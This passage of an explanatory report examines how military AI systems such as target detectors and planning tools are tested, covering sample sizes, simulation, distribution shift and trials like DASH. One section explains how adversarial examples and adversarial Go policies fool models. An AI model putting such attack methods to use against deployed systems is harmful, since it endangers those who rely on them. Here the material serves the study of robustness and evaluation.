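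A 12-test array can miss failures that involve three conditions. If the detector fails only on infrared images taken at night in snow, the array has an even chance of missing the failure, since it leaves out half of the 24 combinations. Testers can cover every group of three or four settings instead, but *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks against combined disturbances, notes that this takes more computing. The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the world into conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. If nobody lists a type of netting, for example, the array cannot cover it.

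Test results are also harder to generalize for machine-learning systems. An engineer who tests a wing at two speeds can use physics to estimate how it will behave at speeds in between. The Department of Defense says that machine-learning systems lack such an underlying theory and often react chaotically to small changes in input. If a system finds a launcher in one snowy night image, that is therefore weak evidence that it will find one in the next, and a covering array may include only one such image.

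Passing every test in an array also does not support a failure rate, because the array gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in use. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compared arrays of different strictness and found that stricter arrays resembled the training data less. Their results could not reproduce the developer's quality figures.

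Combinatorial testing is still a good way to find weak spots before the long series of trials. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, lists it among the techniques testers should use. The manual leaves test agencies to define how much testing is adequate, and suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real environment. It does not yet apply to generative AI.

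### Stopping early and counting earlier evidence

A sequential test lets testers stop as soon as the results are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one version during the Second World War. Testers choose a good failure rate and a bad one, and after each trial they compare how likely the results so far would be under each rate. Suppose that the good rate is 0.1 per cent, the bad rate is 1 per cent, and the testers accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good detector and the same risk of accepting a bad one. They can accept the detector after 326 trials without a failure. One failure adds about 254 trials to that number, and a second within roughly the first 185 trials leads to rejection. A test with a fixed number of trials would need 628 to keep both risks that low. The sequential test saves the most trials when the system is bad. A detector that misses one launcher in ten would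 be rejected after only about 20 trials on average.

Sequential testing works only if the team sets the stopping rule beforehand and keeps to it. A team might plan 299 trials, record one miss, and then extend the test to 473, the published number for one failure. Each number is correct for a test of fixed length. But a detector that misses 1 per cent now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 per cent to 7.6 per cent. If the team extends the test again after a second miss, the probability exceeds 9 per cent. Sequential tests depend on independent trials and realistic images as much as fixed-length tests do.

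Bayesian methods reduce the number of trials needed by counting evidence from before the test. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. The prior can strongly affect the result, and an assessor who chooses a curve for it because the mathematics is convenient may add assumptions without noticing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a more cautious version for driverless cars. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The method then searches through every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the rate that the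 assessor wants to claim, then after n trials without a failure the confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the launcher detector, with an engineering goal of 0.1 per cent and a claim of 1 per cent, the formula gives these numbers.

| Initial confidence that the goal has been met | Trials without failure for 95% confidence in the 1% claim |
|---:|---:|
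| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Good earlier evidence can thus cut the test by more than two-thirds, but an assessor who is only half convinced needs slightly more trials than in the ordinary zero-failure test. A failure also increases the number of trials required by more than it would in the ordinary test. If the assessor with 80 per cent confidence allows that the true miss rate might be as low as one in a million, a single miss raises the requirement from 173 trials to 1,073. An almost perfect detector would hardly ever miss, so the miss counts heavily against the belief that had shortened the test.

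The initial 80 per cent is also hard to justify. A contractor's record offers only limited support for it. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini used, a firm whose last five projects all met their goals has a 6 in 7 chance (86 per cent) of meeting the next one's, provided the new project resembles the old ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that carmakers could base their initial confidence on a simple safety system that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. A tool that ranks targets may have no comparable safety system.

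The earlier data may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad studied records that count a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, and found that even deliberately cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. To use operational logs as evidence, armies would have to record which kind of error occurred, and someone would have to find out later whether a launcher was really there.

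### Simulated trials

Simulation appears to solve the problem of running enough trials, since a computer that runs ten a second can finish 3 million in three and a half days. It can also produce situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a mass attack on an airfield. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook quotes the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, which recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then using real tests to confirm that the simulated behaviour is correct, especially in extreme cases.

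But those 3 million successes support only a claim about failures in the simulator. To make a claim about failures in the field, testers need to know how often simulated and live results would disagree. Suppose they recreate 299 live trials in the simulator and the detector gives the same result every time. By the zero-failure formula, they can claim only that simulation and reality disagree in at most 1 per cent of cases. The lowest limit they can then put on the real failure rate is about 1 per cent, however many simulated trials they run. The 299 live trials could have supported that limit by themselves if they contained no misses.

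A stronger claim needs some other reason to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics. Understanding the physics gives less assurance about how a neural network responds to simulated snow. The Department of Defense warns that testers cannot validate a simulation in regions where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Those tend to be the regions they wanted to simulate. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, which removes much of simulation's speed advantage. The government also needs rights to that software and staff who can maintain it.

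Faster computers have not settled the matter. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each answer is correct. If that program misses the same things as the detector, it will mark those misses as successes.

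Testers can use simulated trials more efficiently by concentrating on difficult situations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If fog makes up 1 per cent of real use but half of the simulated trials, each failure in fog counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The correction depends on knowing how often fog occurs in real use. If an enemy waits for fog before moving its launchers, the 1 per cent figure will be wrong, and so will the calculated failure rate.

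Live and simulated results can also support each other. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) reviews ways to combine evidence from tests of differing realism, using the detection of enemy targets as its example. A programme might run millions of crude simulations, thousands of detailed ones and a few hundred live trials, and use the results at each level to check those from the less realistic level below. Simulated failures are especially useful because testers can recreate each one on the range and see whether the real system fails too.

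## Why do good test scores fail to carry over to new conditions?

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test, and the mix of conditions in the field will be different. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. If a detector errs more often in conditions that were rare in the test but are common in the field, its score will fall even though the software hasn't changed. The National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data.

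### The arithmetic of a changed mix

Suppose that every image of a launcher belongs to one condition, such as open ground or woodland. Let w be the share of images in a condition and e the detector's miss rate there. The overall miss rate is the sum over all conditions:

overall miss rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

In a test, the weights depend on which images the testers collected. In the field, they depend on the terrain, the weather and the enemy. With invented numbers, the launcher detector might perform like this:

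| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test images | Share of field images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ground | 2% | 90% | 30% |
| Woodland | 30% | 8% | 40% |
| Camouflage netting | 40% | 2% | 30% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **5%** | **24.6%** |

The detector finds 95 per cent of launchers in the test and about 75 per cent in the field. Its miss rate in any given condition is the same in both, so the overall rate drops because more of the launchers in the field appear in conditions where the detector misses more often.

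Testers with this table can predict the drop by putting the field shares into the formula, but the rare conditions appear in few test images. In a test of 1,000 images, only 20 would show netting. If the detector misses 8 of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate under netting runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. Because of that uncertainty alone, the overall field miss rate could be anywhere from 18 to 32 per cent. If a condition did not appear in the test, testers have no miss rate for it to put into the formula.

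### New places, sensors and weather

The simplest kind of shift changes the inputs but not the right answers. For example, a picture of a tank in snow has different pixels from a picture of a tank in sand, but the correct label for both is "tank".

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change caused the failure. Simpson gave no sample size.

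Project Maven's reported accuracy also fell in snow. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven and 30 per cent for Maven in snow. The report gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the software and how much from harder images.

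Accounts of Maven's first trials appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. For example, a detector that marks 80 of 100 vehicles, along with 90 bushes and shadows, has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 53 per cent of its marks are wrong.

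More recent detectors lose accuracy too. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find two types of landmine lying on the ground, using only images from Italy. They then tested the detectors on other images from Italy and on images from the United States, where the slope, camera angle, distance and look of the mines also differed. Their main score, mean average precision, rises when a detector finds more mines and when fewer of its detections are false, up to 100 for a perfect detector.

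| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 78.8 | 18.7 |

All 35 mine detectors scored lower in the United States than in Italy. YOLOv12-Small had the best score in Italy, so a programme that relied on that test would have chosen it, but its score fell by almost half in the United States. RF-DETR-Large was the most robust, but it found only about two-thirds of the mines there. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

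Military footage is difficult even for detectors that do well on everyday photographs. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 new videos that no public model could have trained on. None reached a score of 30 at finding people and vehicles. On small objects filmed from the air, none exceeded 10 on a stricter version of the score. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on the aerial videos from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on the ground-level videos from 26.9 to 18.9.

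All the aerial videos came from a site in France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the researchers could not separate the effects of viewpoint and place. They also did not train a detector on the military footage for comparison, so some of the low scores may reflect how hard the footage is for any detector.

Conditions can vary just as much within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied a broadly trained image model to vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It identified the vehicle type correctly 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The researchers linked the difference to video quality. These figures are rough because the three videos supplied only 289 vehicle images. Infrared cameras depend less on daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection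 in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points out that flight altitude, sensors and weather still vary between sets of infrared drone images.

### When frequencies or labels change

A detector's output can also become less reliable when the objects look exactly as they did in the test but are more or less common. If launchers make up a share π of all vehicles, and the detector finds a share r of launchers and wrongly flags a share f of other vehicles, then:

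share of flags that are correct = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

With the rates from the earlier example (r = 95 per cent and f = 1 per cent), 99 per cent of the flags are correct in a test where half the vehicles are launchers. In the region with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, just under half are correct. Once the army has destroyed 90 of those launchers, only about 9 per cent are correct, so an analyst would be wrong to trust the tool as much as at the start of the campaign.

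In other cases the meaning of the evidence changes. Israel's Lavender system, for example, includes changes of address in a person's risk score. In peacetime, frequent moves might be unusual enough to be informative. Once fighting has forced whole districts to flee, someone who moves often may simply be a refugee. Training the system on more examples from before the war would not help, because it would learn a link that no longer holds.

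Accidental differences in labelling between two test sets can also look like a failure of the detector. In the original landmine data, the code numbers for the two mine types were swapped in the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the codes, five detectors' average score on those images rose from 10 to 35, although their predictions had not changed. Liezenga and colleagues found a milder problem in the military footage. The people who labelled it had included a tank's gun barrel in the box around the tank, but detectors trained on civilian vehicles tended to leave the barrel out, so a detector could find the tank and still score lower because its box was too small. Testers therefore need to check that the labels mean the same thing in both sets before concluding that a detector does not transfer.

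### Accidental cues

Training strengthens any pattern that helps a model give the right answers on the training images, even one with no lasting connection to the object. If most of the launcher photographs come from one test range, the model may rely partly on the colour of the concrete. Developers who hold back some of those photographs for testing will not notice, because the held-back photographs show the same concrete. The concrete will raise the test score but will not help the model recognise launchers elsewhere.

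Even a detector that relies on sensible cues, such as a vehicle's shape, can fail when an enemy hides them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Most of these were close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Foliage and netting, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered the score most, while multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly changes the surface texture, lowered it less. The researchers concluded that the detector depended heavily on edges and shape.

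They then added altered copies of the photographs to the training set. Drawing black bars across the vehicles raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, although black bars look nothing like camouflage. Adding realistic camouflage with an image-generating model raised it to 69.9. Almost half of the improvement therefore came from making the detector recognise vehicles that were partly hidden. Neither change noticeably lowered the score on uncamouflaged vehicles.

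With the realistic version, the detector's score on multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The image generator drew this type badly, probably because it had seen few examples in training. Showing it 14 pairs of images with and without such camouflage helped, and the detector's score for that type eventually rose to 79.8, but its overall score on camouflaged vehicles was then 64.9 instead of 69.9. Synthetic images can therefore prepare a detector only for conditions that someone has thought of and can depict.

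Repeated testing in one place can also make a system depend on the conditions there. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a weapon trained on images from many climates but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time developers adjust it to do better there, they may make it worse in the tropics, and they would not find out without a tropical test.

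### Misplaced confidence

Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output. A system is well calibrated if these figures roughly match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten outputs marked 90 per cent are correct. Simpson's target-recognition program was badly calibrated. It reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time, which he called "confidently wrong". The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not a score from an earlier test.

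The usual way of calculating confidence helps to explain how this can happen. A classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the confidence in the one with the higher score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the gap between the two raw scores, and e is a constant, about 2.718. A gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent confidence. The formula does not measure how unfamiliar the image is. If a photograph shows neither class, the program still has to divide 100 per cent between them.

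An inflated figure does more harm when other software uses it. Suppose a program that combines reports accepts the detector's figure of 90 per cent that a launcher is present, or odds of 9 to 1. An intercepted call then doubles the odds to 18 to 1, or 95 per cent. If the detector is right only 25 per cent of the time, the odds should start at 1 to 3, and the same call should raise them only to 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. A commander who asked to see only sites rated above 90 per cent would be shown this one because of the inflated figure.

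Developers can correct confidence figures by comparing them with the true answers on a set of labelled images and then rescaling the figures. This correction may fail under new conditions for the same reasons that the test score does.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy can change the mix of conditions on purpose. If it puts netting on every launcher in the worked example, the miss rate rises from 24.6 to 40 per cent. Against an enemy that can choose the conditions, the relevant figure is the highest miss rate in any condition, and the average is a poor guide to it. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times described autonomous targeting as effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

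An attacker who has a copy of the model can also compute small changes to an input that make the model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. The classifier had labelled the original a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

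They explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a program calculates a raw score by multiplying each of a million inputs by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. If an attacker changes every input by only 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10, far more than the gap of 2.2 that gave 90 per cent confidence. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, so a detector can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to fool. Neural networks are more complicated, but over small changes they often behave in much the same way.

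Such an attack is harder on a battlefield because the enemy needs the model or a good imitation of it, and a pattern painted on a lorry has to work from many angles and distances. The enemy can use a wooden decoy without the model, an imitation of it or such a pattern.

Even programs that outplay every human can have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the new program. It steered games towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo failed to defend in time. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but players trying to win by ordinary means would hardly ever produce those positions. Tseng,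 McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that newly trained attackers could beat all of them.

### How far broader training helps

Better models also tend to do better under new conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the models that had done best on the old test also did best on the new one, and the improvements from one model to the next were larger there.

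Training on more varied images can reduce the losses. RF-DETR-Large, which held up best on the American landmines, builds on DINOv2, a vision model trained on a very large and varied set of unlabelled images. However, varied training data does not fully explain the results. Faster R-CNN, an older design with ordinary training, also kept most of its score. The largest version of YOLO-World, trained on a wide range of captioned images, fell from 89.3 to 51.3.

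A modest amount of local data may help more. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors adapted to new regions without the full labels that training normally requires. They scored 4 to 23 per cent better than detectors trained only on the old region, and more than 50 per cent better than open-set detectors, which are meant to find any object a user names.

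General-purpose models have also improved very quickly on unfamiliar problems, so it is no longer plausible that AI can do only what its training examples covered. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a program must work out for itself. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

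The result is weaker evidence about conflict data. In ARC-AGI-3, a program can act, observe what happens and try something else, and no opponent redesigns the environments to defeat a particular model. A detector gets an image and may never get feedback on whether there was a launcher under the trees. Alblas and colleagues note that military images are also scarce in the data that broadly trained vision models learn from. The gap between 70.3 and 100 per cent also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model, and an army may use different software from the test.

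Current models make mistakes on images that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The paper tested each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure.

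Every question in the set had caused at least one model to fail during development, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary easy questions. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how they would do on 16 answers in a row.

For military use, the pattern of errors matters more than the average score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its single-answer score of 97.8 per cent would give it a 70 per cent chance of 16 correct answers. The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Giving it four tries at each question raised its score by only 0.1 percentage points. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which caused 78 wrong answers, while the other three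 together caused 11. An army that checks one model's output with another may therefore get less protection than it expects, and an enemy who finds such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the stricter measure rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent for vision. Operators also cannot rely on a model to express doubt when it is wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent.

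Vision is nevertheless improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 per cent on the vision questions by the stricter measure, and version 5.2 scored 62.4 per cent. An army could therefore underestimate a new model by judging it on its predecessor's failures, though it could still overestimate the model by relying on a benchmark score. Checking for a large drop in accuracy takes far less work than proving that a failure is very rare. A unit can measure an accuracy of about 75 per cent to within 5 percentage points using 300 independent, labelled images from the region where it will use a detector. That is enough to distinguish it from the 95 per cent in the test report, but the unit would have to repeat the check when the season changed or the enemy started using new netting.

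## What changes when the system proposes plans?

A unit can check a launcher detector against 300 local images because someone can say what each image shows. Nobody can label a whole battle plan in the same way, although people can check parts of it, such as whether a lorry can reach the river by dawn or an aircraft has enough fuel to return. A plan can pass all these checks and still be a bad idea. Most published trials of AI planning tools have measured something close to feasibility, so they are weaker evidence about how the plans would fare against an enemy.

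### Grading without a right answer

Military planning starts with mission analysis, in which a staff reads the situation and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this step. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells a military planning assistant called Donovan.

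Even with such specific items, four trained military planners often disagreed about whether a brief had met them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two planners each mark about two-thirds of the items as failed, that score means they agree on roughly three-quarters of the items, compared with 56 per cent by chance. The planners split two against two on 26 of 190 items.

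The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for conclusions that combined several facts, and 33 per cent for judgements that no document stated. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, American forces have to protect civilians in Cuba. Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one part of its brief and recommended publishing evidence of killings in another. The brief contained no wrong sentence for a reader to find, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

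The researchers had no human-written briefs for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one, so nobody can say whether a human staff would do better or worse than 62 per cent. The twenty models did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Commanders also leave part of the goal unstated. An order to take a bridge by dawn may not mention how many casualties are acceptable or whether the bridge has to survive. In the Cuban crisis, the staff has to prepare plans for regime change while keeping them separate from the protection of civilians, and a good brief points out the tension. Someone also has to decide how much each point matters. *MA-Bench* adds 9 points for a critical finding and subtracts 9 for a critical mistake, so one of each cancels out. Another commander could reasonably choose different weights and rank the models differently.

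Human graders are slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. The judge in *MA-Bench* agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. *WARBENCH* (2026), another test of military decision-making, has a model apply checklists written by three experts in military law. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much outcomes depend on the judge's freedom. He took 378 player actions from nine games of a crisis exercise and kept the dice rolls fixed, so that only the judge could change an outcome. Rerunning the judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust difficulty ratings from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the ratings freely.

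A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. A test report that gave only the success rate would not have shown the disagreement. Epstein measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right, and he has not yet repeated the experiment on graded AI work.

### One result and an enemy who reacts

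A plan's outcome may not be known for weeks, and it is weak evidence of the plan's quality because weather, luck, the skill of the troops and the enemy's mistakes also affect it. Suppose good plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 50 per cent. If a commander thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or mediocre, one success raises the probability that it was good to only 58 per cent. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing a mediocre planning tool, and wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising a good one, would need about 37 comparable operations. The software would probably change several times before an army had fought that many.

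The enemy can also make past results misleading. In this example, which uses invented success rates, an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the enemy can guard only one.

| | Enemy guards the north | Enemy guards the south |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack in the north | 30% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 70% | 20% |

If the enemy guarded the north in 80 per cent of past exercises, a tool that learned from them would recommend the southern road and predict a 60 per cent success rate (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20). Once the enemy notices the pattern and guards the south, the success rate falls to 20 per cent. Choosing the road by coin toss succeeds 50 per cent of the time whatever the enemy does, and no other method guarantees as high a rate. A tester who scored both methods on the past exercises would still prefer the tool.

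A program that plays a closed game like Go does not have to guess the numbers in such a table, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every finished game has an undisputed result. KataGo could therefore learn from every game it played against itself, though it still had weaknesses. War has hidden forces, no agreed list of legal moves, and no way to replay a battle.

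An army can train a program by running a simulation as often as it likes, but the program learns to win in the simulator, not necessarily in real combat. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, warn that self-play still depends on the data behind the simulation, so poor data can teach a program the wrong lessons. They also argue that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence is a July 2025 exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, in which the AI system Donovan never mentioned Taiwan. This is weak evidence because the students had not mentioned Taiwan either, and rapid progress on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark since then counts against such a general claim.

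Human staffs have long tested plans by talking through their own action, the enemy's reaction and their counteraction, a method that Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes. This method covers only the reactions that somebody thinks of, so AI may be useful even if it can't produce a good plan. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a brigade staff asked an AI tool for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The staff kept AI in the background when developing courses of action. A bad question wastes a few minutes of a meeting, so a tool for asking questions needs much less testing than one for writing plans.

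### How errors combine

A planning tool usually works in steps. It might identify a threat, choose an action, match a weapon to the target, add supporting aircraft and set a timetable. If each of the five steps is right 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

Almost one plan in four would contain an error, even though each step does well when tested on its own. With ten steps, the share of plans without an error would fall to 60 per cent.

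Checks between steps greatly reduce errors. If each check catches 80 per cent of the errors and someone corrects them properly, the error rate per step falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and all five steps are right 95 per cent of the time. A single check at the end that caught 80 per cent of faulty plans would in theory do about as well, but an early mistake is harder to see in a finished plan, and correcting it may mean redoing every later step.

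Multiplying the steps' success rates can mislead when errors share a cause. Suppose that all five steps use the same map, that the map is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and that a wrong map spoils every step. Other errors are rare enough that each step is still right 95 per cent of the time. All five steps are then right about 91 per cent of the time, so simple multiplication understates the tool's reliability. It also overstates the value of the checks, because checks that rely on the same map cannot raise the figure above 96 per cent, however much they are improved. The faulty plans that remain are also the most convincing, because all five steps agree with one another and with the checks.

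A plan can fail even when each step is sound on its own, because the steps may rest on conflicting assumptions. The supply section may be based on an attack starting on Tuesday, for example, and the strike section on one starting on Thursday. A plan with a slightly wrong fuel figure, on the other hand, may still work. Testers therefore need to test the whole chain even when they know the error rate of every part.

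### What the planning trials measured

The US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the April trial, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software that suggested actions against a target. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that their average decision time fell to a seventh with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid answers, with errors on a par with human ones. But the unaided scenario always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The organisers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

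In the next trial, which involved matching weapons to targets, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but Claude said some of its plans were not fully workable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true if people made about as many mistakes.

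This speed shifts work to the people who check the plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case Henley mentions, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 solutions to a problem would be faulty, and an officer spending one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300.

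The third trial, in September, covered whole courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and replaced their usual classified data with unclassified approximations. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had converted all the briefing material into a form its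 software could use. Ohlund said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans and had a true success rate of 80 per cent, the best score among them would average about 91 per cent by luck alone. A fairer test would give the winner a fresh set of problems. The third trial was also weak on weather, which had caused trouble in the second. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

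In May 2026 the air force connected tools for all three tasks, which could allow errors to accumulate. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports one captain's statement that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. Henley gives no error rate for the connected tools. Another DASH trial followed in July. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools for recommending actions and generating plans.

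The army has tried similar tools at its staff college, where 14 students took about five hours to carry out a mission analysis by hand and two students with AI agents took two hours, or roughly 70 person-hours against 4. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rates the AI brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent when slides that relied on graphics are excluded. The AI brief left out risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The rating also uses the human brief as the standard, so an AI brief that improved on it could score lower for being different. The army has since included COA-GPT in a large experiment and hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

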